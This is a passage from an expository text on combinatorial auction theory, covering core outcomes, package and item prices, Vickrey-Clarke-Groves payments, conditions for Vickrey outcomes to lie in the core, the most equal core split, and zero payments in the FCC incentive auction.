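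again with no negative variables. A bidder's payoff must be at least what it could gain from any package at its prices, and the auctioneer's payoff must be at least the revenue from any allocation. For given bidders' payoffs, the lowest prices that satisfy the first constraint are $\max\{v_i(z) - \pi_i,\ 0\}$, the same prices as before. The second constraint then requires $\pi_0$ to be at least the maximum revenue, which is the same as meeting all the core constraints.

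The dual's minimum equals the original program's maximum, $w(N)$, so the payoffs in the dual's optimal solutions are exactly the core splits. For the split $(10;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, the prices in the table satisfy every constraint and the dual total is 13. If bidders 1 and 2 instead get their Vickrey payoffs of 3 each, $\pi_0$ must still be at least 10 because of bidder 3's price of 10, so the total is at least 16. The auction can create only 13, so the players can't all have those payoffs.

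The program also suggests how an auctioneer could find prices without knowing the bidders' valuations. In *Duality in Combinatorial Auctions*, Bikhchandani and Ostroy compare the auctioneer to someone who calls out candidate solutions to the dual. Bidders answer with the packages they like best at those prices, and the auctioneer uses the answers to adjust the prices. In the auction that de Vries and colleagues design, prices start low. If the auctioneer can't satisfy everyone, it picks a smallest possible group of bidders whose demands conflict and raises the prices of the packages they asked for.

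The exact match between prices and the core depends on having one auctioneer. Bichler and Waldherr point out that Bikhchandani and Ostroy's equilibria don't always cover the whole core in exchanges with several sellers, so they developed a different program for exchanges.

### Discounts that keep the same winners

If bidder $i$ lowers each of its bids by $\pi_i$, but never below zero, its new bids equal its package prices. Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou (2025), in *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising*, arrive at the core through such bid reductions. They study auctions for commercial breaks in online videos, where several ads can win and each winner pays its bid. When only one ad can win, advertising exchanges often tell the winner afterwards how low it could have bid and still won. Lahaie and colleagues work out what an exchange could tell several winners at once.

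Suppose each winner may take a discount no larger than its winning bid, and losers take none. Lahaie and colleagues prove that the discounts are in the core computed from the bids exactly when every allocation that was optimal before the discounts stays optimal whichever bidders take them. When all the bidders take their discounts, this condition is the same as revenue maximisation at package prices. If it holds in that case, it also holds when only some bidders take theirs, because a winner who turns down its discount leaves that money with the auctioneer, and, as Lamy notes, a split in the core stays there when payoff moves from a bidder to the auctioneer.

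Their example has a 30-second break, one 30-second ad and two 15-second ads. Each advertiser bids 10, so the two short ads win. Either winning advertiser could lower its bid to zero and still have its ad shown, because the other's bid of 10 matches the bid for the long ad. If both bid zero, they would lose. In the two-licence example, either bidder 1 or bidder 2 could cut its bid by 3 if the other's bid stayed the same. Together they can cut their bids by only 3 in total, which is the core's limit on their combined payoffs.

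Lahaie and colleagues also cover losers who raise their bids. If bidders 1 and 2 keep bidding 7 and 6, bidder 3 can raise its bid from 10 up to 13 and the original allocation remains optimal. If the winners cut their bids by 2 in total, bidder 3 can raise its bid by only 1. The winners' cuts and bidder 3's raise must total at most 3. The general version of this limit defines an extended core that covers both kinds of change.

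An exchange can send each advertiser a single number instead of a new bid for every possible outcome. To justify this, Lahaie and colleagues cite Bernheim and Whinston's result that when winners pay their bids, a bidder always has a best response in which it seeks the same profit on every package. The theorem about discounts takes the bids as given, so it holds whether or not they match the advertisers' true values.

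### When simpler prices are enough

Personal package prices always exist, but they are cumbersome. In the planned US sale of twelve licences, each bidder would need 4,095 prices. Bidders may also resent the differences between their price lists. In the table above, bidder 1 could buy both licences for 5.5, while bidder 3 would have to pay 10. These prices would not last if bidder 1 could resell the pair.

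Sometimes a price for each good is enough. In the two-licence example, if A costs 5.5 and B costs 4.5, bidders 1 and 2 each buy one licence, and bidder 3 would gain nothing by buying both for 10. Separate prices are also enough for every other core outcome in the example, because the core requires A to cost at most 7, B to cost at most 6, and the two together to cost at least 10.

But item prices may not exist, even with two bidders and two goods. Suppose bidder 1 values the pair AB at 3 and either good alone at 0, while bidder 2 values any non-empty package at 2. The efficient allocation gives both goods to bidder 1. Bidder 1 will buy them only if the two prices add up to at most 3. Bidder 2 will buy nothing only if each good costs at least 2, which makes the pair cost at least 4, so no item prices meet both conditions.

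Personal package prices, which can differ by bidder and by package, support the core divisions of utility. In this example, the core gives bidder 1 between 0 and 1 and bidder 2 nothing. For the split $(2.5;\ 0.5,\ 0)$, bidder 1 can buy the pair for 2.5 or either single good at a price of 0, and bidder 2 pays 2 for any package. At these prices bidder 1 prefers the pair, bidder 2 can't gain from buying, and the auctioneer can't earn more than 2.5, since giving one good to each bidder would earn only 2.

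Another linear program shows how far item prices are from working. It drops the variables for whole allocations and requires only that bidders don't use more than one unit of each good in total, so its dual has one price per good. In the example, bidder 1 can get half of the pair, worth 1.5, and bidder 2 can get half of A and half of B, worth 2. The total of 3.5 is more than any real allocation can create. *Selling Multiple Complements with Packaging Costs* (Finster, 2024) builds on a classic result by Bikhchandani and Mamer that item prices work exactly when fractions like these can't increase the total.

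If every bidder regards the goods as substitutes, allowing fractional allocations doesn't raise the total value, and item prices exist. Bidder 1 doesn't meet this condition, because a higher price for A could make it stop wanting B as well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bidder 3 in the two-licence example also wants both goods or neither, yet item prices exist there.

### Item prices may cover only part of the core

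Even when item prices exist, they may leave out much of the core. Take the earlier auction of two identical items, in which bidder 1 values one item at 12 and both at 13, and bidder 2 values one at 12 and both at 20. It is efficient for each to get one. For identical items with falling marginal values, Lahaie and Lubin use a dual program with a single price $p$ per unit. With two units for sale, it minimises

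$$\pi_1 + \pi_2 + 2p$$

where each bidder's payoff must be at least its value for any number of units minus their price. The minimum is 24, the total value, and it occurs at any price from 8 to 12. Below 8, bidder 2 would want both items, and above 12, neither bidder would want any.

At the lowest of these prices, each bidder pays 8 and the auctioneer earns 16. The Vickrey payments of 8 and 1 are also in the core but earn the auctioneer only 9. A common price can't produce these payments because the two bidders pay different amounts for identical items. Bikhchandani and Ostroy note that bidders typically pay more at even the lowest item prices than they do in the Vickrey auction.

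Shapley and Shubik proved that core outcomes in their assignment game correspond exactly to prices that balance supply and demand. This result depends on each house having its own owner. In the earlier example of two identical licences, worth 7 to one bidder and 2 to the other, a single auctioneer can charge 6.5 and 1 and the outcome is still in the core. If the licences had separate owners, the owner who received 1 could offer to sell to the high bidder for less than 6.5. Competition between the owners would push the two prices together.

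### The same package prices for everyone

Anonymous package prices fall between item prices and personal package prices. They set one price on each package for all bidders. They don't help in the example where bidder 1 values the pair at 3. Single goods must still cost at least 2 each so that bidder 2 doesn't want to buy one, and the pair can cost at most 3. At those prices, the auctioneer would rather sell the goods separately for at least 4.

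The problem arises because bidder 2 values A and B at 2 each but the pair at only 2. A valuation is superadditive if two packages with no items in common are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Lahaie and Parkes (2012), in *Fair Package Assignment*, prove that if all valuations are superadditive, the core consists of exactly the outcomes that anonymous package prices can support. Core outcomes are then also free of envy, because all bidders choose from the same price list. Such prices are not guaranteed to exist for any broader class of valuations that includes all superadditive ones.

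In the earlier example with goods A, B and C, package prices work but item prices don't. One auctioneer sells the goods to three buyers, who want AB, BC and AC and each value their pair at 1. Suppose the first buyer wins. Nobody needs C on its own, so its item price would have to be zero. The other two buyers would then stay out only if A and B cost at least 1 each, but the first buyer wouldn't pay 2 or more for a pair worth 1. Anonymous package prices solve this by charging 1 for any package with at least two goods and nothing for a single good. The auctioneer can sell only one pair, so it earns 1, as in the only core outcome.

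Finster extends such prices to sellers who care how the goods are divided. A government selling farmland might want one farmer to own neighbouring plots, so it could offer them more cheaply as a package than separately. Finster proves that when there is one unit of each good, anonymous package prices exist if the buyers' values are superadditive and the seller's costs favour larger packages. The seller still sets its discounts in advance, so farmers with high enough values can buy the plots separately.

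Simpler prices also seem to make auctions run better. Lahaie and Lubin cite simulations in which auctions with item prices finished faster than those with package prices and performed better when bidders didn't bid sincerely. Laboratory experiments gave similar results. An auctioneer may therefore prefer approximate item prices to exact package prices, even though some bidders may then want a package they don't receive.

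### Prices for capacity in a network

Item prices can support core outcomes for complements if the goods are divisible. If bidders in the example without item prices could buy fractions of the goods and get the same fractions of their values, the division worth 3.5 would be possible, and prices of 1.5 per good would support it.

*Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (Csáji and Csercsik, 2026) applies this idea to gas pipelines. Each bidder states where its gas enters and leaves the network, how much it wants to ship and what each unit is worth. A linear program chooses the routes, and its dual gives a price for the capacity of each pipe. That price measures how much the total value would rise if the pipe could carry slightly more. Each bidder pays the capacity prices along its route, plus the cost of the gas and its transport.

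Csáji and Csercsik prove that these payments always give a core outcome. Their proof splits a group's value into its members' gains at the going prices and the network's profit, as in the proof for package prices. In one of their examples, two pipes run in series and each can carry one unit. Bidder X needs both pipes, Y needs only the first and Z only the second, and each values its shipment at 2. Y and Z win. Each capacity price can be anywhere between 0 and 2, but the two must add up to at least 2 so that X does not want to buy both. Together, these prices give every core outcome. The Vickrey payments would both be zero.

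A capacity price can also make a bidder's payment negative. Suppose the forward flow in a gas pipe can exceed the backward flow by at most one unit. Bidders A, B and C each want to ship a unit forward, which is worth 8, 6 and 4 to them after the cost of the gas. Bidder D values shipping a unit backward at 3. D's shipment cancels one forward unit, so A and B can both ship, for a total value of 17. The capacity price must be between 4 and 6 so that B wants to ship and C does not. A and B each pay this price, D receives it, and the auctioneer keeps the other payment.

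The earlier proof that payments can't be negative assumes that the other bidders can keep their packages if one bidder leaves. That assumption fails here, because without D only one of A and B can ship, and the total value falls to 8. D therefore adds 9 to the total value, although its own shipment is worth only 3.

Csáji and Csercsik caution that their guarantee may fail for goods that can't be split or rerouted. A train needs a particular sequence of track sections at particular times, and getting only part of that sequence is useless. A linear program that allows fractional allocations may then overstate the value that real timetables can create. If it does, prices for single track sections and time slots can't support the best allocation.

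## How much each participant can receive in the core

In the two-licence example, bidders 1 and 2 can each receive anything from 0 to 3 in the core, bidder 3 always receives nothing, and the auctioneer can receive anything from 10 to 13. In any auction with one auctioneer, the auctioneer's highest core payoff is $w(N)$ and each bidder's lowest is zero, because the core includes the outcome in which the winners pay their full values. A bidder's highest core payoff is its marginal contribution, the amount by which total value falls if the bidder is absent:

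$$m_i = w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Half of the proof has already come up in the argument that core payments can't be negative. Everyone except bidder $i$ must receive at least $w(N \setminus \{i\})$, so at most $m_i$ is left for bidder $i$. The other half is to find a core split that gives bidder $i$ exactly this much. Ausubel and Milgrom use the one in which the auctioneer takes everything else:

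$$\pi_0 = w(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \pi_i = m_i, \qquad \pi_j = 0 \ \text{ for every other bidder } j$$

These payoffs add up to $w(N)$. A coalition that includes the auctioneer and bidder $i$ receives all of $w(N)$, and no coalition can create more. A coalition with the auctioneer but without bidder $i$ receives $w(N \setminus \{i\})$, and it can't create more because it has no members outside $N \setminus \{i\}$. A coalition without the auctioneer can create nothing. So no coalition blocks the split.

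Bidder 1's marginal contribution is $13 - 10 = 3$, and the split is $(10;\ 3,\ 0,\ 0)$. Bidder 1 pays 4 for licence A, and bidder 2 pays its full value of 6 for licence B.

A bidder's marginal contribution measures how hard the bidder is to replace, which can be very different from how much it values its package. If a fourth bidder also valued licence A at 7, bidder 1's marginal contribution would drop to zero, and bidder 1 would have to pay the full 7 in every core outcome. A losing bidder's marginal contribution is always zero, because the others can keep the same allocation without it.

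### The Vickrey auction and its low revenue

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey described an auction that gives every bidder its marginal contribution at the same time. For a single good, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey also covered several identical goods. Later economists combined his design with work by Clarke and Groves to cover any set of goods, and many papers call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

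Each bidder reports its valuation, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total value. Bidder $i$ then pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part:

$$p_i = w(N \setminus \{i\}) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x_j^*)$$

Subtracting this payment from $v_i(x_i^*)$ gives bidder $i$ a payoff of $w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\}) = m_i$. Bidders have no reason to lie about their values because each bidder's payment depends only on the other bidders' reports and the chosen allocation.

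In the two-licence example, this gives the payments of $10 - 6 = 4$ for bidder 1 and $10 - 7 = 3$ for bidder 2. The auctioneer's revenue is

$$w(N) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i = 13 - 3 - 3 = 7$$

which is 3 less than the lowest revenue in the core. Bidders 1 and 2 together deprive bidder 3 of a pair worth 10, but each pays only for the loss it causes on its own. When the auctioneer works out bidder 1's payment, it subtracts the 6 that bidder 2 gains from the sale, and it subtracts bidder 1's 7 when it works out bidder 2's.

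Revenue can be zero even when there is plenty of competition. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder would pay \$2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences, and two others would each pay \$2 billion for a single licence. The two small bidders win. If either of them left, the most value the remaining bidders could get from the licences would be \$2 billion, which the other small bidder already gets, so neither pays anything. If the government had sold the pair as one lot, all three bidders would have been willing to pay \$2 billion for it.

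In this example, a new bidder can reduce revenue. If only one small bidder takes part, it ties with the large bidder, and the winner pays \$2 billion. When the second small bidder joins, revenue drops to zero. The small bidders also have a reason not to merge. Suppose that merging would raise their combined value from \$4 billion to \$4 billion plus $X$. As separate companies they pay nothing, but the merged company would have to pay \$2 billion to beat the large bidder. They gain from merging only if $X$ is more than \$2 billion, although any positive $X$ would raise the total value to all players.

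A higher value can have the same effect as an extra bidder. If bidder 1's value for licence A in the two-licence example rises from 7 to 10, bidder 1 alone can match bidder 3. Bidder 2's payment then falls from 3 to zero while bidder 1 still pays 4, so the auctioneer's revenue falls from 7 to 4. The lowest core revenue stays at 10, because the winners together must still pay at least the 10 that bidder 3 would pay.

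*Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a higher value can reduce Vickrey revenue even when no bidder is like bidder 3, who wants several goods or none. Suppose two bidders want one licence each, and both value licence A at 2 and licence B at zero. One of them wins A and pays 2. If bidder 2's value for B rises to 2, each bidder can have a licence, and both pay nothing. The outcome is still in the core, as it was before the change, because the bidders no longer compete for the same licence. A fall in revenue therefore doesn't prove that a Vickrey outcome is unstable.

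### When bidders disagree about the best core split

If the Vickrey split is in the core, it gives each bidder the most it can receive in any core split, so no bidder prefers another. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the Vickrey split is outside the core, no core split is every bidder's favourite, and every core split gives the auctioneer more than the Vickrey auction would.

When the Vickrey split is outside the core, no core split is every bidder's favourite. In any core split, no bidder receives more than its marginal contribution, and at least one receives less, since otherwise the split would be the Vickrey split. That bidder would prefer a core split in which it receives its full marginal contribution. The bidders also receive less in total than in the Vickrey auction, and because the total value is the same, the auctioneer receives more.

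A core split is bidder-optimal if no other core split is at least as good for every bidder and better for at least one. When the Vickrey split is outside the core, there are always several bidder-optimal splits. In the two-licence example, they are the core splits with $\pi_1 + \pi_2 = 3$, such as $(10;\ 3,\ 0,\ 0)$, $(10;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$ and $(10;\ 0,\ 3,\ 0)$. Bidder 1 prefers the first of these, and bidder 2 prefers the last.

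The auctioneer happens to receive 10 in all of them, but bidder-optimal splits can also differ in revenue. Suppose three bidders value licences A, B and C respectively at 5 each, a fourth values the pair AB at 9, and a fifth values the pair AC at 9. The three small bidders win. To keep the large bidders out, the payments for A and B must total at least 9, and so must the payments for A and C. Two bidder-optimal outcomes meet these conditions:

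| | Payment for A | Payment for B | Payment for C | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for bidder 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Best for bidders 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

A discount of 1 for bidder 1 uses up the slack in both conditions. If bidder 1 pays full price instead, bidders 2 and 3 can each receive a discount of 1. The Vickrey auction would give all three bidders the discount and raise only 12.

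### When the Vickrey split is in the core

Three conditions bear on this question, and their names are easy to confuse. Each one below implies the next:

$$\text{goods are substitutes for every bidder} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{bidder-submodularity} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{buyers are substitutes}$$

The weakest of them, that buyers are substitutes, is the exact condition for the Vickrey split to be in the core. ("Buyers" here means the bidders.) Let $m_T$ be the value lost when a whole group $T$ of bidders is absent. Maniyar calls buyers substitutes if removing any group costs at least the sum of the losses from removing its members one at a time:

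$$m_T = w(N) - w(N \setminus T) \ \ge\ \sum_{i \in T} m_i \quad \text{for every group } T$$

This is the usual case when bidders compete for the same goods. If one leaves, another can take its place, which limits the loss, but if both leave, neither can replace the other.

Bikhchandani and Ostroy proved that this condition holds exactly when the Vickrey split is in the core. The proof compares the total that everyone outside $T$ receives in the Vickrey split, $w(N) - \sum_{i \in T} m_i$, with what they could create on their own, $w(N \setminus T) = w(N) - m_T$. They have no reason to block exactly when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means $m_T \ge \sum_{i \in T} m_i$.

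The two-licence example fails this test. Removing either bidder 1 or bidder 2 lowers total value by 3, from 13 to 10, because bidder 3 then takes the pair. Removing both also lowers it by 3, which is less than $3 + 3$, because bidder 3 still takes the pair. Bidders 1 and 2 don't replace each other, because each needs the other to beat bidder 3.

Bidder-submodularity requires a bidder to add no more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, among coalitions that include the auctioneer:

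$$w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \ \ge\ w(S' \cup \{i\}) - w(S') \quad \text{whenever } 0 \in S \subseteq S' \text{ and } i \notin S'$$

Branzei and colleagues showed that single-object auctions always have this property. It makes buyers substitutes, as we can see by removing the members of $T$ from the auction one at a time. Removing the first member, $i$, reduces the total value by exactly $m_i$. Each later member leaves a group smaller than $N$, and it contributes at least as much to that group as it does to $N$. The total loss $m_T$ is therefore at least the sum of the members' marginal contributions to $N$.

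An auctioneer may care about this stronger condition because it often doesn't know who will take part. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that bidder-submodularity holds exactly when the Vickrey split is in the core for every possible set of participants. If bidder-submodularity fails, some set of participants includes two bidders $i$ and $j$ such that $i$ adds more value when $j$ is present than when $j$ is absent. Removing both bidders then reduces the total value by less than the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone, so the auctioneer and the remaining bidders can block the Vickrey split.

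Suppose a fourth bidder who values the pair at 20 joins the two-licence example. It wins both licences and pays 13, the highest total value the other bidders could get from them. With all four bidders present, buyers are substitutes and the outcome is in the core. If the fourth bidder does not take part, the Vickrey payments are again 4 and 3, and the auctioneer and bidder 3 can block the outcome. The game with four bidders therefore satisfies the weaker condition but is not bidder-submodular.

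### From goods to bidders

Both conditions depend on the coalition values, which an auctioneer can't know before seeing the bids. The auctioneer may have a better idea whether the goods are substitutes, in the earlier sense that a higher price for one never reduces a bidder's demand for another. That condition concerns a single bidder's valuation, while the other two compare the contributions of different bidders.

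Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if goods are substitutes for every bidder, the game is bidder-submodular. When a new bidder joins a group and takes some goods, the other members have fewer left, which affects them much like a rise in the prices of the goods taken. Because the goods are substitutes, the remaining ones become more valuable to these members. The next bidder to join then takes goods that the group values more highly, so that bidder adds less to the total value.

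Milgrom (2011), in *Substitute Goods and Multi-Item Auctions*, gives a shorter proof based on item prices. Let $u_k(p)$ be the most that bidder $k$ can gain by buying at item prices $p$. For a coalition $S$ that includes the auctioneer, define

$$F(p, S) = \sum_{\text{goods } g} p_g + \sum_{k \in S,\ k \ne 0} u_k(p)$$

$F(p, S)$ is at least $w(S)$ at any prices, because the group's value consists of its bidders' gains and its payments for the goods. When goods are substitutes, some prices balance supply and demand, and at those prices $F(p, S)$ equals $w(S)$. So $w(S)$ is the minimum of $F(p, S)$ over all prices.

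Two facts about $u_k$ complete the proof. Higher prices never help a bidder, and if goods are substitutes, raising the prices of two goods together hurts a bidder at least as much as the two separate increases combined. The second fact holds because a higher price for A costs a bidder money only if it buys A, and a higher price for B can only make it more willing to buy A.

Now let $p$ be the prices that minimise $F$ for the coalition $S \cup \{i\}$, and $q$ those that do so for $S \cup \{j\}$. Write $p \vee q$ for the list with the higher of the two prices for each good, and $p \wedge q$ for the list with the lower. Then

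$$\begin{aligned}
w(S \cup \{i,j\}) + w(S) \ &\le\ F(p \vee q,\ S \cup \{i,j\}) + F(p \wedge q,\ S) \\
&\le\ F(p,\ S \cup \{i\}) + F(q,\ S \cup \{j\}) \\
&=\ w(S \cup \{i\}) + w(S \cup \{j\})
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $F$ is never below the coalition's value. To get the second line, we use the fact about joint price rises for the members of $S$ and, for bidders $i$ and $j$, the fact that higher prices never help. Bidder $i$ therefore adds no more to the coalition after $j$ joins than before, which is bidder-submodularity.

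Bidder 3 in the two-licence example breaks the rule about joint price rises. If each licence costs 4, bidder 3 gains 2 by buying both. Raising either price to 7 reduces this gain to zero, and so does raising both. The joint rise therefore reduces bidder 3's gain by 2, which is less than the total reduction of 4 from raising each price alone.

A game can be bidder-submodular even if some bidder doesn't regard the goods as substitutes. If bidder 3 valued the pair of licences at 14 instead of 10, it would win both and pay 13. The Vickrey split would then be in the core, and would still be in the core no matter which bidders dropped out.

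Ausubel and Milgrom consider such examples misleading because an auctioneer has to choose the rules before knowing whether the pair is worth 10 or 14 to bidder 3. Suppose there are at least four possible bidders and one unit of each good, and bidders may have any additive valuation, in which a package is worth the sum of the values of its goods. If any possible valuation violates the substitutes condition, Ausubel and Milgrom show how to choose additive valuations for other bidders that put the Vickrey split outside the core. Bidders 1 and 2 have such valuations in the two-licence example. The Vickrey auction is therefore least reliable when some bidders need several goods together, which is also when package bids are most useful.

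### A cap for each bidder

When buyers are substitutes, the core has a much simpler description. Maniyar shows that a split is in the core if and only if the payoffs add up to $w(N)$, nobody has a negative payoff, and no bidder receives more than its marginal contribution:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \pi_i = w(N), \qquad \pi_0 \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le \pi_i \le m_i \ \text{ for every bidder } i$$

Every core split meets these conditions, whether or not buyers are substitutes. When buyers are substitutes, the converse also holds, and every split that meets the conditions is in the core. In such a split, the members of any group $T$ of bidders receive at most the sum of their caps, which is at most $m_T$ because buyers are substitutes. Everyone else therefore receives at least the total value minus $m_T$, which is what they could create without $T$, so they can't gain by leaving. With twenty bidders, this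 replaces more than a million coalition constraints with twenty caps.

In the earlier auction of two identical items, bidder 1 values one item at 12 and both at 13, and bidder 2 values one at 12 and both at 20. Total value is 24. It falls to 20 without bidder 1 and to 13 without bidder 2, so bidder 1 can receive at most 4 in the core and bidder 2 at most 11. The core is a rectangle because each bidder can receive any amount from 0 to their maximum, whatever the other receives. The auctioneer's lowest payoff in the core is $24 - 4 - 11 = 9$, which is the Vickrey revenue.

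In the two-licence example, a cap of 3 on each small bidder's payoff would by itself allow a square of payoff pairs. The two payoffs also can't add up to more than 3, so the core is only the triangular half of the square that meets this limit. The Vickrey split gives each small bidder 3, which is the corner of the square farthest from the core.

### The most equal core split

Even when the Vickrey split is stable, the auctioneer may get nothing. In an example from Maniyar, the auctioneer has three identical licences, and two bidders want one each, which they value at 10 and 8. There are enough licences for both, so both pay zero in a Vickrey auction. The resulting split, $(0;\ 10,\ 8)$, is in the core. The core also contains every other split in which each bidder pays between zero and their full value, including $(18;\ 0,\ 0)$, where both pay their full values.

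The auctioneer could earn 8 by offering only one licence and making the two bidders compete for it. This tactic does not affect the core, which depends only on the value that each group can create. The auctioneer and the bidder who values a licence at 10 already receive 10 between them.

In a paper published in November 2026, Maniyar looks for the fairest split within the core, using a strict test of equality called Lorenz dominance. One split is more equal than another with the same total if its poorest player gets at least as much, its two poorest players together get at least as much, and so on up the list. For many pairs of splits, neither is more equal than the other by this test. For example, the poorest player gets more in $(7, 1, 2)$ than in $(5, 5, 0)$, but the two poorest together get less.

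Maniyar proves that if buyers are substitutes, exactly one core split is at least as equal as every other by this test. The auctioneer receives an amount $\sigma$, and each bidder receives either $\sigma$ or its marginal contribution, whichever is smaller:

$$\pi_0 = \sigma, \qquad \pi_i = \min\{\sigma,\ m_i\}, \qquad \text{where } \ \sigma + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{\sigma,\ m_i\} = w(N)$$

One can find this split by starting everyone at zero and raising all the payoffs together. A bidder's payoff stops rising when it reaches its cap, and the others keep rising until the payoffs add up to the total value. With the three licences, nobody reaches a cap, so everyone receives 6, and the bidders pay 4 and 2.

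In another of Maniyar's examples, bidder 1 values good A at 60, while bidders 2 and 3 value good B at 40 and 30. Bidder 1 has no competition for A, so its cap is 60. Bidder 2's cap is 10, because replacing it with bidder 3 would lower the total value by 10. Bidder 3's cap is zero. In the Vickrey auction, bidder 1 pays nothing and bidder 2 pays 30, so the split is $(30;\ 60,\ 10,\ 0)$. The most equal core split is $(45;\ 45,\ 10,\ 0)$. Only bidder 1's payment changes, from 0 to 15.

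This split is always in the core when buyers are substitutes, because it takes payoff from the bidders who receive the most in the Vickrey split and gives it to the auctioneer. It is also the most equal split in the core. Any player who receives less than $\sigma$ is a bidder at its cap, so no core split can give that bidder more, and all the other players receive the same amount.

Under this rule, the auctioneer receives at least an equal share of the total value and never less than any bidder. The auctioneer has this advantage because no other participant can take its place, whereas competition from other bidders lowers the most that each bidder can receive.

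When buyers aren't substitutes, the formula can produce an unstable split. In the two-licence example, it gives $\sigma = 7$ and therefore the Vickrey split $(7;\ 3,\ 3,\ 0)$. The most equal split in the core is $(10;\ 1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, with the same payments of 5.5 and 4.5 as before. Some auctions have no most equal core split at all. In one that Maniyar constructs, the core contains both $(4.5;\ 2.5,\ 0.5,\ 4.5)$ and $(5;\ 2,\ 1,\ 4)$. The poorest player gets more in the second, but the three poorest players together get 7.5 in the first and 7 in the second. No other core split is at least as equal as both.

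### Bargaining towards an equal split

An efficient auction that rewards honest bidding can't generally produce the most equal split, so Maniyar designs a bargaining game for players who already know the coalition values. The winners keep their goods and bargain only over payments. The auctioneer proposes a division of the total value, and the bidders accept or reject it in turn. A bidder who rejects leaves with a guaranteed payoff, and the auctioneer makes a new proposal to the rest.

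The bidder is guaranteed the larger of two amounts. The first is the payoff the auctioneer has just claimed for itself, or the bidder's cap if that is smaller. The second is what would be left for the bidder if the auctioneer took its claim and every other bidder received an amount equal to that claim, or its own cap if that is smaller.

Suppose the total value is 100 and two bidders have caps of 60 and 20, so the most equal core split is $(40;\ 40,\ 20)$. If the auctioneer claims 60, bidder 1 can reject the claim and leave with 60. The auctioneer and bidder 2 then have only 40 to share, and the auctioneer ends up with 20. If the auctioneer instead claims 30 and offers bidder 1 nothing, bidder 1 can leave with $100 - 30 - 20 = 50$, and the auctioneer ends up with 30. The auctioneer can do no better than 40, and Maniyar proves that when buyers are substitutes, every equilibrium of the game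 gives the most equal core split.

The players reach this split even though the rules don't prescribe it. But the rules aren't neutral, because they let a rejecting bidder claim as much as the auctioneer, which already makes equality the standard. They also require someone to calculate each bidder's marginal contribution and enforce the guarantees.

One can dispute whether the auctioneer and the bidders should get equal amounts. Maniyar counts the auctioneer as a full player because low revenue in a government sale is a loss to the public. But a government's payoff of 6 may be spread over a whole population, while a company's payoff of 6 goes to its owners, so equal payoffs need not benefit people equally. The formula also leaves out how rich the bidders are.

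### Zero payments in the US incentive auction

Vickrey payments were outside the core in the FCC auction where T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular paid nothing for their frequency blocks. In *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (2017), Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, who all worked on the auction, analyse the bids from the stage that determined which blocks each winner got.

The two companies' blocks were in the area around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, which had seven blocks, A to G. Each company had won three, and Dish had won one. The rules guaranteed every winner adjoining blocks, so Dish's block had to be A, D or G. It bid \$237,000 for G and nothing for the others. Giving it G would have meant moving both competitors:

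| | Bid if Dish gets A | Bid if Dish gets G |
|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0 | \$237,000 |
| T-Mobile | \$3.5 million for B, C and D | \$0.4 million for A, B and C |
| U.S. Cellular | \$8.7 million for E, F and G | \$4.0 million for D, E and F |
| Total | \$12.2 million | about \$4.6 million |

Dish got A. If the auctioneer had ignored T-Mobile's bids, U.S. Cellular's preference for E, F and G would still have kept Dish out of G. If it had ignored U.S. Cellular's bids, T-Mobile's preference for B, C and D would have done the same, because with T-Mobile in those blocks, giving Dish G would have split U.S. Cellular's blocks. Dish would have received G only if the auctioneer had ignored both companies' bids, so neither company paid.

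If the bids equal the bidders' values, T-Mobile's marginal contribution is \$3.5 million and U.S. Cellular's is \$8.7 million, which add up to \$12.2 million. Ignoring both companies' bids would reduce the total value by only \$11.963 million, because Dish's \$237,000 bid would remain. This reduction is smaller than the sum of the two contributions, so buyers are not substitutes, for the same reason as in the two-licence example.

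Ausubel and colleagues find that the Vickrey payments were too low to be in the core in 38 of the 228 auctions at this stage. In three of the 38, the bidders paid nothing, which, as far as the researchers know, had not been observed in practice before. With the same bids, core payments would have raised only \$4.4 million more in total, or about 3% of this stage's revenue of \$136 million. The auction as a whole raised almost \$20 billion. Bidders might have bid less if they had expected to pay more, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a different rule would have raised.

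The FCC may have had a good reason to keep these payments low. The auction could close only if the main bidding raised enough money, and revenue from the later stage didn't count towards that target. Ausubel and colleagues suggest that bidders who expected to get their preferred frequencies cheaply could afford to bid more in the main stage. They think a rule that guarantees core payments is probably better when the auctioneer doesn't care which stage the money comes from.

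In the DeKalb and Kenosha area, Maniyar's formula would raise far more than the lowest core payments, which total \$237,000. Although buyers are not substitutes here, its split happens to satisfy all the core constraints. The government and U.S. Cellular would each receive \$4.35 million, and T-Mobile would receive its cap of \$3.5 million. To reach this split, U.S. Cellular would pay \$4.35 million for its three blocks and T-Mobile would still pay nothing. U.S. Cellular might well call that unfair. But every division that gives the government between \$237,000 and \$12.2 million, with neither company paying more than its bid, is equally stable, so the argument can't be settled by appealing to the core.

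## How to test an outcome and compute one in the core

An auctioneer who has found an efficient allocation still needs payments that no coalition can block. With $n$ bidders, there are about $2^n$ constraints, one for each coalition, and writing down each constraint requires finding the best allocation for that coalition alone. If each allocation took a second to find, listing every constraint would take about 12 days with 20 bidders and 35,000 years with 40.

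### Testing every constraint at once

The auctioneer can avoid the list by solving one allocation problem with discounted bids. It subtracts each bidder's payoff from all of that bidder's bids, stopping at zero, and then looks for the allocation with the highest total:

$$z(\pi) = \max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{v_i(x_i) - \pi_i,\ 0\}$$

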